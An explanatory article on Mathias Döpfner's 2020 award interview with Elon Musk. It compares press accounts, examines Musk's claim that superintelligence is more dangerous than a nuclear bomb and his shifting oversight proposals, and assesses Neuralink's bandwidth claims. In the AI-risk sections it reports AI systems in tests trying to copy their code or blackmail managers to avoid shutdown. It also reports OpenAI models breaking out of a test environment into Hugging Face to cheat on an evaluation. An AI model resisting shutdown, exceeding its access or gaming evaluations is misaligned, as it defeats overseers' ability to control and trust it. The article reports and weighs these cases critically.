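# Mathias Döpfner's 2020 Axel Springer Award interview with Elon Musk

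## What was the interview, and how reliable is the record of it?

On 1 December 2020 the German media company Axel Springer gave its annual award to Elon Musk at its headquarters in Berlin. Mathias Döpfner, the company's chief executive, interviewed Musk on stage during the ceremony, which the company streamed live. Over the next few days its outlets also published an interview between the two men. Across the two versions, Musk said that an AI far more capable than people could be more dangerous than a nuclear bomb, that he hoped for a relationship that would benefit both human and machine intelligence, and that he expected people to reach Mars in about six years. The stage conversation and the published interview are worded differently, and press reports of the evening contradict one another on several points, so it matters which source a quotation comes from.

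Musk was 49 and running several companies. The CEO Magazine listed his posts: founder, chief executive and chief designer of the rocket company SpaceX, chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, founder of the tunnelling firm The Boring Company, and co-founder of Neuralink, which develops a brain–computer interface (a device that carries signals between the brain and a computer). He had also co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, and had been its first co-chair. That year, SpaceX had carried astronauts to the International Space Station, and investors valued Tesla at $554 billion, almost triple Toyota's value, according to Schmidt (2020), in *Musk predicts full autonomy from 2021, says EVs will double electricity demand*. Tesla was also building a large factory at Grünheide, outside Berlin.

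According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Tower of Industries* (2019), Döpfner started as a music critic, became editor-in-chief of the daily *Die Welt*, and took over Axel Springer in 2002. The company also publishes the tabloid *Bild* and bought the news site Business Insider in 2015. Döpfner took Silicon Valley as his model and sent three executives to live in Palo Alto. In 2016 he began inviting technology leaders to Berlin to collect the Axel Springer Award, at events the magazine called "onstage interviews and coronations".

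The award carries no money, and its format changes to suit each winner, according to Events by Pace, the agency that staged the 2018 ceremony. Axel Springer's executive board, which Döpfner heads, picks the winner after employees make suggestions, as CleanTechnica reported in *Tesla's Elon Musk Will Be Honored With The 2020 Axel Springer Award* (2020). The first three winners were Mark Zuckerberg, Tim Berners-Lee and Jeff Bezos. The board does not honour only executives. The fourth winner, Shoshana Zuboff, is a scholar whom Axel Springer praised for criticising how companies such as Google and Facebook collect personal data. Later winners include Sam Altman of OpenAI and, in 2026, the investor Peter Thiel, according to Leipziger Zeitung's *And the 2026 Axel Springer Award goes to Peter Thiel* (2026).

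The theme of Musk's award ceremony was "Mission to Mars", and the organisers had turned a conference room on the 19th floor into a spaceship. *Axel Springer Award Winner Elon Musk Drives Hopes* (EEDesignIt, 2020) describes people in spacesuits in the cockpit, screens showing a launch, and a 360-degree film about Musk's early life. Musk compared it to "a Disney ride" and told Döpfner that the company could charge for it. Jens Spahn, then Germany's health minister, gave the tribute and credited Musk with making "seemingly crazy ideas" real. Satellite Evolution quotes Spahn in a text that reads like an Axel Springer press release. At the end, the presenter gave Musk a vinyl record of a song Musk had written.

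*SpaceX CEO Elon Musk predicts people will walk on Mars* (2020), Space Explored's notes from the evening, records Musk and Döpfner discussing topics from Mars and self-driving cars to brain implants, birth rates and the meaning of life. Musk distinguished the "very narrow" AI software in a Tesla from the systems that worried him. These included artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and "digital superintelligence", his term for a system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. *Elon Musk says humans will travel to Mars in six years* (Sawant, 2020) reports that he named AGI and population collapse when asked for the world's biggest problems. Musk also described a Mars settlement as a form of insurance against existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

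### The interviewer as host

When Axel Springer announced the prize, Döpfner called Musk one of the "most brilliant engineers of the digital age". The company had already given Musk car-industry prizes in 2014 and 2019, and he announced the Grünheide factory on the second occasion.

The company also meant to make money from the evening. In the brochure *Eine Hommage an große Pioniere unserer Zeit* ("a homage to great pioneers of our time", 2020), Axel Springer's advertising arm, Media Impact, offered sponsors advertising on Bild.de in the style of editorial articles, their logo in congratulatory advertisements across the group's titles, and a private tour of the Tesla factory with Musk. These were plans from the autumn, and some may not have been carried out. Still, the company was offering sponsors access to Musk while its chief executive was preparing to question him.

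Döpfner did sometimes follow up. When Musk said that Tesla would release full autonomy the next year, Döpfner asked whether this meant Level 5, at which a car needs no human intervention, and Musk said yes more than once, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk ‘Extremely Confident’ of Tesla Full Self-Driving Release in 2021* (2020). After Musk warned about low birth rates, Döpfner asked whether he had any project to deal with them. Musk mentioned having six children. Döpfner also asked about AI and China, where the two men's interests differed. Axel Springer does no business in China, as Columbia Journalism Review noted, while Tesla has a factory in Shanghai.

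Döpfner also asked softer questions, such as whether Tesla might buy a rival carmaker. Reuters' *Tesla CEO says he is open to friendly deal with rival carmaker* covered Musk's reply that Tesla would discuss a friendly merger. InsideEVs' *Would Tesla Consider Buying Volkswagen Or Any Other Legacy Automaker* gave reasons to doubt the premise. It compared Tesla's operating cash flow of $4.3 billion with Volkswagen's $23.5 billion, and questioned why Tesla would want a company with dealerships and combustion engines.

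Neither Electrek nor Tesla North reports that Döpfner challenged Musk on his record as a forecaster or on the safety figures Musk cited for Tesla's Autopilot, although there were grounds to do so. In Electrek's *Elon Musk is ‘extremely confident’ Tesla will release full autonomy* (2020), Fred Lambert recalled Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis by the end of 2020, which was then four weeks away. Lambert also called the safety figures "extremely flawed" because they depend on when the system is on or off.

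Business Insider's reporters did some of this checking afterwards, although Axel Springer owns the site. *Elon Musk makes clear his stance on self-driving cars, AI oversight* (Choi, 2020) paired Musk's optimism with a statement from the US road-safety regulator that no car on sale could drive itself. *Elon Musk is 'highly confident' SpaceX's Starship will ferry humans to Mars* (Business Insider, 2020) reported that the Mars date had slipped by two years since 2017.

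The setting seems unlikely to have led Musk to exaggerate how soon he could send humans to Mars. Protothema's *Elon Musk swears he'll send humans to Mars by 2026* (2021) raised the possibility that he was talking up the date for people who had just given him a prize for innovation. But he had already suggested 2026 in a 2016 presentation, as Teslarati recalled in *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk confident Starship will launch humans to Mars* (2020). At most, the friendly setting explains why nobody there disputed the date.

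The relationship drew more scrutiny four years later, when *Welt* published an article by Musk endorsing the AfD, a far-right German party. Some in the newsroom resisted, and the paper printed a critical commentary alongside it. Thorsten Benner, a political analyst in Berlin, argued in Die Zeit's *I Recommend a Defiant Composure* (2025) that publication looked like a favour to Musk, and linked it to Axel Springer's plans to expand in the United States. Benner also counted Spahn among the politicians who had courted Musk. The favour is Benner's inference and is weak evidence of what Döpfner had in mind in 2020, but it is a reason to read the award interview as one episode in a long business acquaintance.

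### Where the reports disagree

The best evidence for the stage conversation is the recording, which Axel Springer's audience could watch live and which later went up on YouTube, according to Teslarati (2020). Written reports are second-hand, and their small differences seem to come from reporters typing from the stream. Fox News quotes Musk as saying that people should "strive" for a city on Mars, while Business Insider has "aspire". The Debrief's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Have Humans on Mars by 2026* puts a remark about Musk's "main focus" in quotation marks, though Business Insider had printed the same words as paraphrase. One difference affects the meaning. Sawant quotes Musk as wanting life insurance "for humanity", while Fox News and The CEO Magazine give the broader aim "for life as a whole".

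The accounts contradict each other most plainly on whether Musk called a Martian city a "Plan B". CleanTechnica's *Frank Thelen Shares His Thoughts On Meeting Elon Musk* reports that Musk wants "a city on Mars where people can live, a Plan B". But according to Tesmanian's *Watch The 2020 Axel Springer Award Ceremony* (2020), Döpfner introduced the phrase by asking whether SpaceX was meant as a tourism business or as a Plan B for life on Earth, and Musk answered, "Its not exactly Plan B". Sawant also reports a denial, as does Choi, drawing on the published interview. No other account supports CleanTechnica's version, which is almost certainly wrong. Musk's denial was not firm, however, because he had just called a Martian city insurance, which is close to what most people mean by a Plan B.

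Translation from German might account for some of this. Musk spoke English, but CleanTechnica's quotations are clipped and include "atomic bomb" where Sawant and Space Explored have "nuclear bomb", as one would expect if somebody had translated the German *Atombombe* back into English. This is a guess, because CleanTechnica gives no source for the quotations, and it would explain only the choice of words. The same passage has Musk suggesting a first trip into orbit "next year", where Tesmanian, Fox News and Choi all give two or three years. An ordinary translation error would not produce that difference. Hasty condensing is a likelier cause, and it also led to an error in Space Explored's notes, which have Musk hoping to reach the orbit of Mars in two to three years.

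Reports also differ on whether SpaceX was to "launch" people to Mars by 2026 or "land" them there. In Tesmanian's transcription, Döpfner asked when "human beings will land on Mars for the first time", and Fox News and Business Insider kept that verb. The Debrief and Teslarati wrote of launching a crew. Their reading is defensible because Musk reached the date by counting launch windows, the periods about every 26 months when Earth and Mars are well placed for a flight. The journey takes months, so a crew that left at the very end of 2026 would land in 2027. Since Döpfner asked about landing and Musk did not correct him, "land" is the safer report of what Musk agreed to, though he may not have had the difference in mind. The reports also vary between "fairly" and "highly" confident, and both are accurate because Fox News quotes both.

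Musk gave separate forecasts for self-driving cars, and reports of them appear to conflict when the forecasts are treated as one. Sawant's headline puts fully autonomous cars ten years away, while Electrek has Musk "extremely confident" of full autonomy the next year. Schmidt reports both and explains that Tesla would release the capability to its own customers in 2021, while ten years was Musk's estimate for almost all new cars, whoever made them. A third figure, about 20 years, was for replacing every car already on the road, since factories renew about 5% of the world's fleet each year. Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Honored with Axel Springer Award* applied the 20 years to new cars, which seems to be a mistake.

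### One conversation or two?

It is unclear whether the published interview is an edited version of the stage conversation or the record of a separate meeting. Choi's account of the published interview, dated 7 December, mentions neither the award nor an audience. The interview and the stage conversation share much of their content, including the estimates of six years until the first person reaches Mars and two or three years until Musk's own first spaceflight, and the rejection of "Plan B". Frank Thelen, a guest at the ceremony, found Musk's answers there "sometimes a bit long and unstructured", so an editor would have had good reason to tighten them for print.

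However, the difference in wording goes beyond trimming. In Space Explored's notes on the stage interview, Musk is "not against people driving"; in the published interview, he is "definitely not trying to take anyone's steering wheel away". Both lines could come from one long answer. But Media Impact's programme for sponsors also listed a panel discussion with Musk at the Tesla factory at 13:45 the same day, so Döpfner and Musk may have had another occasion to talk. It is unclear whether the panel took place, and it would not have been a one-to-one interview.

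Of Musk's two best-known remarks about AI, the comparison with a nuclear bomb is better documented, because several reporters heard it on stage. His hope for a "symbiosis" that "mutually benefits digital and biological intelligence" comes from the published interview, as reported by Choi. Neither Sawant nor Space Explored mentions it, though both covered the AI part of the evening.

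## Why did Musk call superintelligence more dangerous than a nuclear bomb, and who did he think should oversee it?

According to Sawant, Musk said on stage in Berlin that "digital superintelligence has the potential to be more dangerous than a nuclear bomb." Space Explored's notes have "could be" in place of "has the potential to be" and then, after a gap, "We can't have inmates running the asylum." The idiom describes a place where the people who need supervision have taken charge. The notes don't specify who the inmates are. Musk may have meant the machines, but he more likely meant the companies that build AI, because Sawant reports that he called for government oversight in the same part of the conversation.

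The warning did not extend to Tesla's narrow AI. A car, he said, was not going to take over the world.

In the published interview, Musk also worried about the people behind AI. According to Choi, he asked "who's using it, and who controls it", and whether it would serve the public. This differs from the fear that AI will escape everyone's control, and it may need a different remedy. If the danger is that a government or company has too much control over AI, state oversight could make matters worse. Musk did not separate the two dangers, and he asked for "some kind of government oversight" without naming a body or its powers. He also wondered whether people own their phones or the phones own them, then turned to his hope for symbiosis.

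### Where the comparison came from

Musk had been comparing AI with nuclear weapons for six years. In August 2014 he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*).

He went further in March 2018 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas. *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads* (Lepitak, 2018) reports that he accused AI experts of wishful thinking, saying they disliked the idea of a machine smarter than themselves. Musk said AI was more dangerous than nuclear warheads "by a lot", but he limited the claim to superintelligence. Lesser AI would cause job losses and produce better weaponry, but it was not a "species-level risk", according to Eurasia Review's *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than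 Nukes’*. His Berlin wording, which included "potential", is closer to his 2014 tweet than to his 2018 speech.

In Austin, Musk used the comparison to argue for regulation. International Business Times quotes him as saying, "Nobody would suggest that we allow anyone to just build nuclear warheads", so it was "insane" to have no oversight of something worse. Taken literally, this argument supports stricter control than he wanted. He asked only for a public body to confirm that everyone was developing AI safely, but no company may build warheads unless a government commissions it to, however safely it works.

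### What the comparison needs

No report of the Berlin evening includes Musk explaining why a superintelligence would be more dangerous than a nuclear bomb, but his other remarks and AI researchers' arguments offer an explanation. A nuclear bomb has no aims and works only once, when somebody sets it off. Making one requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can produce and inspectors can count.

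Somebody must first build a system far more capable than people. At SXSW, Musk pointed to AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in about 70 hours, according to Preliasco's *Our Last Innovation* (2018). A system that was similarly superhuman at general problem-solving could work on its own design, and each improvement would help it find the next.

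The system must also pursue goals that conflict with what people want. This can happen without malice, and Preliasco gives the example of an AI that misinterprets a command. Two weeks before the festival, Musk tweeted that general AI would have an "open-ended utility function" (Morris, 2018, *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*). A utility function measures what a system tries to achieve, and if it is open-ended, the system never reaches a point where it has done enough.

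The system must also resist correction. Almost any goal gives it a reason to resist, because it cannot reach the goal once somebody has switched it off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made this argument for years. A column on Russell in The New World lists tests in which AI systems tried to copy their code or blackmail managers to avoid a shutdown. The column goes too far in saying that AI "invariably" behaves badly when testers give it a reason. Testers design such scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it.

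Finally, the system must be able to spread. Unlike a bomb, software can copy itself from one computer to another. If all these steps hold, the danger continues after the first disaster, and people face an opponent that can plan around their defences. If any step fails, AI may still be very dangerous, but mainly as a tool that people use.

AI and nuclear weapons differ less in their need for scarce resources than they seem to. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), Musk said that chips and electricity were holding AI back. Governments can watch large data centres, much as they watch enrichment plants. But unlike a bomb, a trained model is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy. Meta gave away its Llama 2 model in 2023, and no government could now collect every copy.

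Some recent evidence supports the step from goals to unwanted behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on an internal evaluation. The models were pursuing a test score, not trying to avoid a shutdown, so the case supports only part of the argument.

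Even a complete argument shows only how bad the worst case could be. Whether superintelligence is more dangerous overall also depends on how likely that case is, and Musk's estimates of this have varied. SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could 'kill us all'* (2023) reports that in September 2023 he put the chance that AI would "kill us all" at "above zero" and said, "I think the chance is low". By 2025 he was saying 10% to 20%, as Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, reminded him in the 2026 interview. With a world population of about eight billion, that equals 0.8 to 1.6 billion expected deaths.

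Musk gave Minton Beddoes no new figure for the risk. He said it was "not zero", and when she asked whether he still believed in 10–20%, he talked about the heat death of the universe. The transcript on the page *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) does not support that page's summary, which says he maintained the old estimate. He said people were unlikely to be in control in ten years. He argued that if AI surpassed people by more than people surpass chimpanzees, it was hard to imagine people in charge.

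### The case against it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the assumptions behind Musk's comparison in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. In their view, even a very capable system has only the power that people and institutions give it, and people tend to grant that power slowly, after tests, where mistakes are dangerous. A system that took commands too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They would keep control by familiar means, such as limits on what a system can access, monitoring, and mechanisms that cut it off when it misbehaves. They regard catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals as a speculative risk and warn that policies made to prevent it, such as restricting AI to a few companies, could leave society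 more fragile.

This fairly describes how a hospital or a power station adopts technology, but it is less reassuring about AI laboratories. The models that reached Hugging Face gained access nobody had decided to give them. Competition also pushes developers to move early. Allison Duettmann, a safety researcher at the Foresight Institute, argued at SXSW that once some groups are developing AGI, every other group has an incentive to do the same.

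Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the breach was a security failure with ordinary remedies. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder, described it in similar terms and predicted that such attacks would become one of the most common kinds of cyberattack. The central disagreement is whether defences that work on today's models would work on a far more capable one that had learned to pass the tests. Nobody can check that directly until such a model exists, which is a reason to be cautious and not to be confident either way.

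Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, made a simpler objection at the same festival, saying that AI would do good if people used it with that intention, according to Lepitak. His objection addresses the worry about who controls AI, but not the case of a system that does something its users never intended.

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, questioned Musk's sincerity, saying that Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he took the threat seriously. Musk replied in his tweet about utility functions that Pinker had confused the narrow AI in a car with general AI. This was a good answer about Tesla, but it does not apply to xAI, the company Musk announced in July 2023 to build general AI himself.

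Russell made a different nuclear comparison in Handelsblatt's *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, saying that someone who makes sure reactors don't explode is not a sceptic about nuclear energy. People want reactors for their benefits, and regulators license them, so Russell's comparison fits the oversight Musk asked for in 2018 better than Musk's own comparison to a nuclear bomb.

### From a public regulator to review by rivals

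Musk said in 2018 that he did not normally favour regulation, but that AI needed a public body with "insight and then oversight". He described the same sequence in September 2023, after more than 20 technology and civil-society leaders met US senators behind closed doors. According to Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’* (2023), he told reporters that a group should first study the field, then propose rules, hear the industry's objections and turn the eventual consensus into law. He thought Congress was "not yet" ready to be the referee. Parisi (2023) reported in *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum* that he called for a federal department of AI. An attendee cited by Edgerton (2023) in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* said he told senators at the meeting to worry less about self-driving cars than about "deeper AI" and data centres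 large enough to see from space.

By then Musk had his own AI company, xAI, to protect. Fortune (2023) observed that the leaders' recommendations "largely tracked with their companies' interests". Musk's are harder to explain this way because a strict regulator would have bound xAI too, although a newcomer can gain when rules slow the companies ahead of it. In August 2024 he wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it.

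Musk's tone changed more than his estimate of the danger. In July 2025 he said he would want to be there to see AI arrive even if it proved bad for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). A year later he told Minton Beddoes that nobody could stop AI and that his philosophy was to "enjoy the ride". He admitted that he had helped speed it up, because he had co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and some of its staff had left to start Anthropic, which he now called the leader. In October 2026 he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that the threat to human survival remained, but that since no individual could halt the race, it was better to take part and try to steer it. Huxiu published the conversation in Chinese as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). By then xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had become part of SpaceX. Musk's optimism "conveniently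 serves his own interests", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

In the Economist interview, Musk also proposed a new plan for oversight, in which AI companies would check one another's models before the government stepped in. The leading labs would talk every week or two and give one another a week or two to test each new model before its release. Testers would use the model remotely, so its developer would not have to hand it over. If they found a serious danger and the developer did nothing, they would alert the government, which could then limit the release. Musk was elaborating on a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for the US government to set up a body through which the industry would regulate itself.

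Musk said an official without deep technical understanding would struggle to judge a new model, while rivals have the skill to find its faults and a motive to point them out. He compared review by rivals to the Motion Picture Association, the industry group that rates films. He also cited Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. He said Amazon spotted the danger and called the White House.

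The Mythos example does not support him very well. Amazon competes with Anthropic but is also a major investor in it, and Anthropic had at first refused to release the model publicly because of its hacking ability. Governments also have more expertise than Musk acknowledged. British and American government institutes have tested some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release since 2024.

Rivals also have mixed motives. A lab could exaggerate a danger to delay a competitor, or overlook one in the hope that the competitor would return the favour, and a mistake would matter far more than a wrong film rating. Review might also come too late. It would begin when a model was ready for release, but the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. And xAI has not joined the Frontier Model Forum, where six large companies already share information about threats but do not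 share unreleased models. The plan's main attraction is speed. Musk wanted it to start immediately and thought six months was a long time to wait.

Musk still wanted the state to have the last word. When Minton Beddoes described how the US government had held up Mythos, he said it should have that power. But his position on who should inspect the models first has changed since the 2020 Berlin interview. The 2026 plan leaves most of the oversight to the AI companies, which may be the "inmates" he referred to in 2020.

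The law in 2026 matches neither position. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but they don't need permission to release a model. This provides some of the insight Musk wanted in 2018 but little of the oversight. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government oversee unreleased models. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to Musk's earlier view because it allows the European Commission to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, restrict their sale and, since August 2026, fine their makers. None of these rules requires rivals to inspect one another, but they suggest an answer to Musk's point about competence, since a regulator can demand information and outside tests without being able to build a frontier model itself.

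### What he expected of China

In Berlin, when Döpfner asked about China, Musk said it was unfair to assume that the country would be reckless with AI. Chinese officials had seemed concerned about AI when he talked to them, and he expected "stronger oversight" there than elsewhere, Sawant reports. Musk had a commercial reason to be polite. In a 2025 interview on the website of his think tank, GPPi, Thorsten Benner said that Musk depends heavily on his business in China and regularly panders to its leaders.

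The expectation was still partly right. Since August 2023, China has required providers of public generative-AI services that could sway opinion to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment. No US federal law requires this. But the Chinese rules mostly cover content, including political content, and do little to address a system that escapes control.

Musk says he raised that danger with China's senior leaders in 2023. *Elon Musk Warns Chinese Leaders That AI Could Take Over the Country*, by Tangermann, reports that he said "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence" on a call the day he unveiled xAI, and added that the warning seemed to resonate. Musk is the only source for the leaders' reaction, though a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson more or less confirmed Beijing's interest in international cooperation on AI rules. Mike Gallagher, a Republican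 congressman on the call, objected that the Communist Party would use AI for "total tech totalitarian control". Musk replied that rivalries between states would look parochial beside a superintelligence, which is true only if the main danger is the superintelligence itself. Gallagher was raising the question Musk himself had asked in the published interview, about who controls AI and for whose benefit.

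By 2026 Musk thought there was a good chance that Chinese companies would lead the field at some point, because China has much more electricity. He therefore wanted Chinese labs in the review scheme, with warnings going to Beijing as well as Washington. Including them is the best argument for his plan over a purely American regulator, which could keep a Chinese model out of the United States but could not stop its release elsewhere.

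### The self-driving forecast

Much of Musk's urgency in 2026 came from a forecast that AI could exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. At the Berlin event in 2020, he predicted that Tesla would release full autonomy to its customers in 2021, a date that has now passed. Drive Tesla Canada's *Elon Musk confident Level 5 autonomy will be achieved in 2021* (2020) noted that he was unsure how long regulatory approval would take, but according to Electrek, he expected at least some jurisdictions to permit it in 2021.

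Regulators were not the obstacle to full self-driving at Tesla. According to a memo by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Tesla's director of Autopilot software told the department on a call in March 2021 that the system was at Level 2, at which a driver must supervise constantly, and that Musk's public statements about Level 5 did not match engineering reality. Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024. When it opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car to monitor it. In July 2026 The Economist's reporters saw Teslas drive themselves off the assembly line in Texas, a much easier task than driving anywhere in any conditions.

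Musk had already missed a date before 2021, having told the SXSW audience in 2018 that autonomous cars would be on the road the following year. These missed dates are a good reason to discount his dates for superintelligence. They have less bearing on how dangerous such a system would be, and general AI has advanced much faster since 2020 than Tesla's cars have.

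## Could a brain implant let people keep up with AI?

In the published interview, Döpfner asked whether machines would one day serve people or the other way round, and Musk answered by talking about phones. He wondered "who is the master of who?", Choi reports, and thought "symbiosis" described the relationship better than service did. On stage, he said the first products of Neuralink, his implant company, would let quadriplegics control "a computer or a phone, just by using their mind", according to Sawant. In Space Explored's notes, a remark about Neuralink ends with "you should own your own data".

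In Berlin and elsewhere, Musk has argued that a Neuralink implant can restore lost abilities, give people abilities that nobody has now, and make advanced AI less dangerous. So far, trials in people have mainly tested the first claim.

### Restoring lost abilities

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. Those in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, fire in different patterns for different movements. A spinal injury usually leaves these patterns largely intact, because the damage is further down. Neuralink's implant picks up the pulses through electrodes on thin, flexible threads. During training, the user tries to move a hand, or imagines moving it, while watching a cursor, and software learns which patterns go with which direction. The software can then steer the cursor from the patterns alone, while the user watches the screen and corrects it. More electrodes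 give a better estimate of what the user intends. According to Tim Urban's long Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), the researcher Andrew Schwartz compares this to the sample size in a political poll.

Musk and Neuralink described the original design in a 2019 paper, *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels*. It had up to 3,072 electrodes on 96 threads, and a surgical robot could insert six threads a minute. The company tested it in rats, with a cable to carry the data. The current implant, the N1, has only 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, but it is wireless, about the size of a coin, and implanted in the skull.

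The first person to receive one was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016 and used his computer with a stick held in his mouth. On 28 January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix removed a disc of his skull and Neuralink's robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex, as Vance recounts in *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine. The implant was meant to let him browse the web, send texts and play chess by thinking about where the cursor should go. Vance exaggerates when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", because the implant gives him control of a cursor and he would still use a chatbot through a screen.

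Researchers measure the speed of such a cursor in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The user selects targets on a grid. Researchers subtract the number of mistakes from the number of correct selections and count each remaining selection as log₂(N − 1) bits, where N is the number of targets. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* gives the example of one net correct selection per second among eight targets, which is log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits per second. Neuralink reported in May 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and 8.0 later. Its engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

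In the best-known complication, some of Arbaugh's threads pulled out of his brain within weeks of the surgery, and his cursor slowed down until Neuralink improved the software. In August 2024 Musk said that only 10% to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes (roughly 100 to 150) were working, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Neuralink changed the surgery for the second recipient to keep the threads in place, and about 400 of that recipient's electrodes were giving signals.

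Musk hoped to have ten implant recipients by the end of 2024, but in January 2025 he counted three. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the number had passed 30 by late November 2026. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration had also approved a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device, according to the same article. The trial is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. The implant is still experimental and does not cure paralysis, so Musk promised too much when he said in Berlin that Neuralink would "help cure brain and spine injuries".

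Before Neuralink had any human patients, Dennis DeGray typed 18 words a minute with an earlier brain implant, according to Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*. Other research groups have since decoded intended speech at 62 words a minute. Neuralink's main advance for users is a wireless device they can use at home.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister question how many paralysed patients need surgery. They argue that most can hear and speak, so they could dictate text and direct a robot with a few spoken commands. They accept that implants could greatly help people who struggle to speak, including many with ALS. But they also point to the risk of losing support, because the main companies behind an earlier generation of eye implants went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their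 eyes. Someone with a Neuralink implant would likewise depend on the company for software and repairs.

### Going beyond normal ability

Musk wants implants to speed up communication with computers as well as restore lost abilities. He told Urban in 2017 that this communication was "extremely slow, particularly output", because a person on a phone is "moving two thumbs very slowly". A direct link to the brain would remove the need to type. In 2024 he predicted that implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years.

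This assumes that people have far more to express than their bodies can transmit. Zheng and Meister tested that idea by estimating how much information people handle in various tasks. Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or two words per second, with five characters per word. If the typist were equally likely to press any of about 30 keys, each keystroke would carry nearly five bits. But a reader of English can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit, and the total is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could therefore produce about 1,000 different strings in the next second (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

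The fingers could still be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister looked at tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Specifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, so he absorbed 11.8 bits per second while his hands had little to do. The record rates for memorising were about 18 bits per second for a shuffled pack of cards and about 5 for binary digits.

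If thought itself runs at this speed, a faster connection to a computer will not help much. Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that our inner life is much richer than what we can express. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist thanked in their paper, told Scientific American for *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to get round the limit.

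The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table lists 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, although the method they used for typing would give only about 13 for speech. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that they left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would produce "a vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times (2024). His objection is a good reason to expect that a high-capacity implant could help someone control a robotic limb smoothly. It supports Musk's argument less, because that argument is about exchanging ideas with an AI, and Sauerbrei called the case for a limit on conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

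A better reply for Musk is that all these measurements depend on what people eventually do with their bodies, since even the speedcuber has to turn the cube. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain and says that its size is an open empirical question. But Jiang doubts that an implant could use much of it. The brain prepares words that a person never decides to say, so an implant that sent them all would not convey what its user meant to say. The user has to choose and confirm what to send, which takes time. This problem also makes Musk's remark about owning one's data more important than it was in 2020, because a better implant would record more thoughts that its user meant to keep private.

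Some gain seems possible. The average person types 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. Reaching the speed of speech would multiply that by three to nine, depending on which estimate for speech is right. But people can already reach that speed by dictating, without surgery. Arbaugh's results also suggest that the number of electrodes soon stops being the main constraint, since he came within about 20% of the engineers' mouse speed with most of his electrodes not working.

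At a megabit per second, a person would express in one second what a fast typist produces in about 28 hours, and no measurement suggests that anyone has that much to say. Musk's own evidence for the bottleneck is also weak. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people communicate at less than one bit per second averaged over a whole day. If they can manage ten or more whenever they want to, then something other than their thumbs is limiting them for most of the day. In the same conversation, he allowed that having to fit a thought into a few words may be useful, because it forces people to work out what matters.

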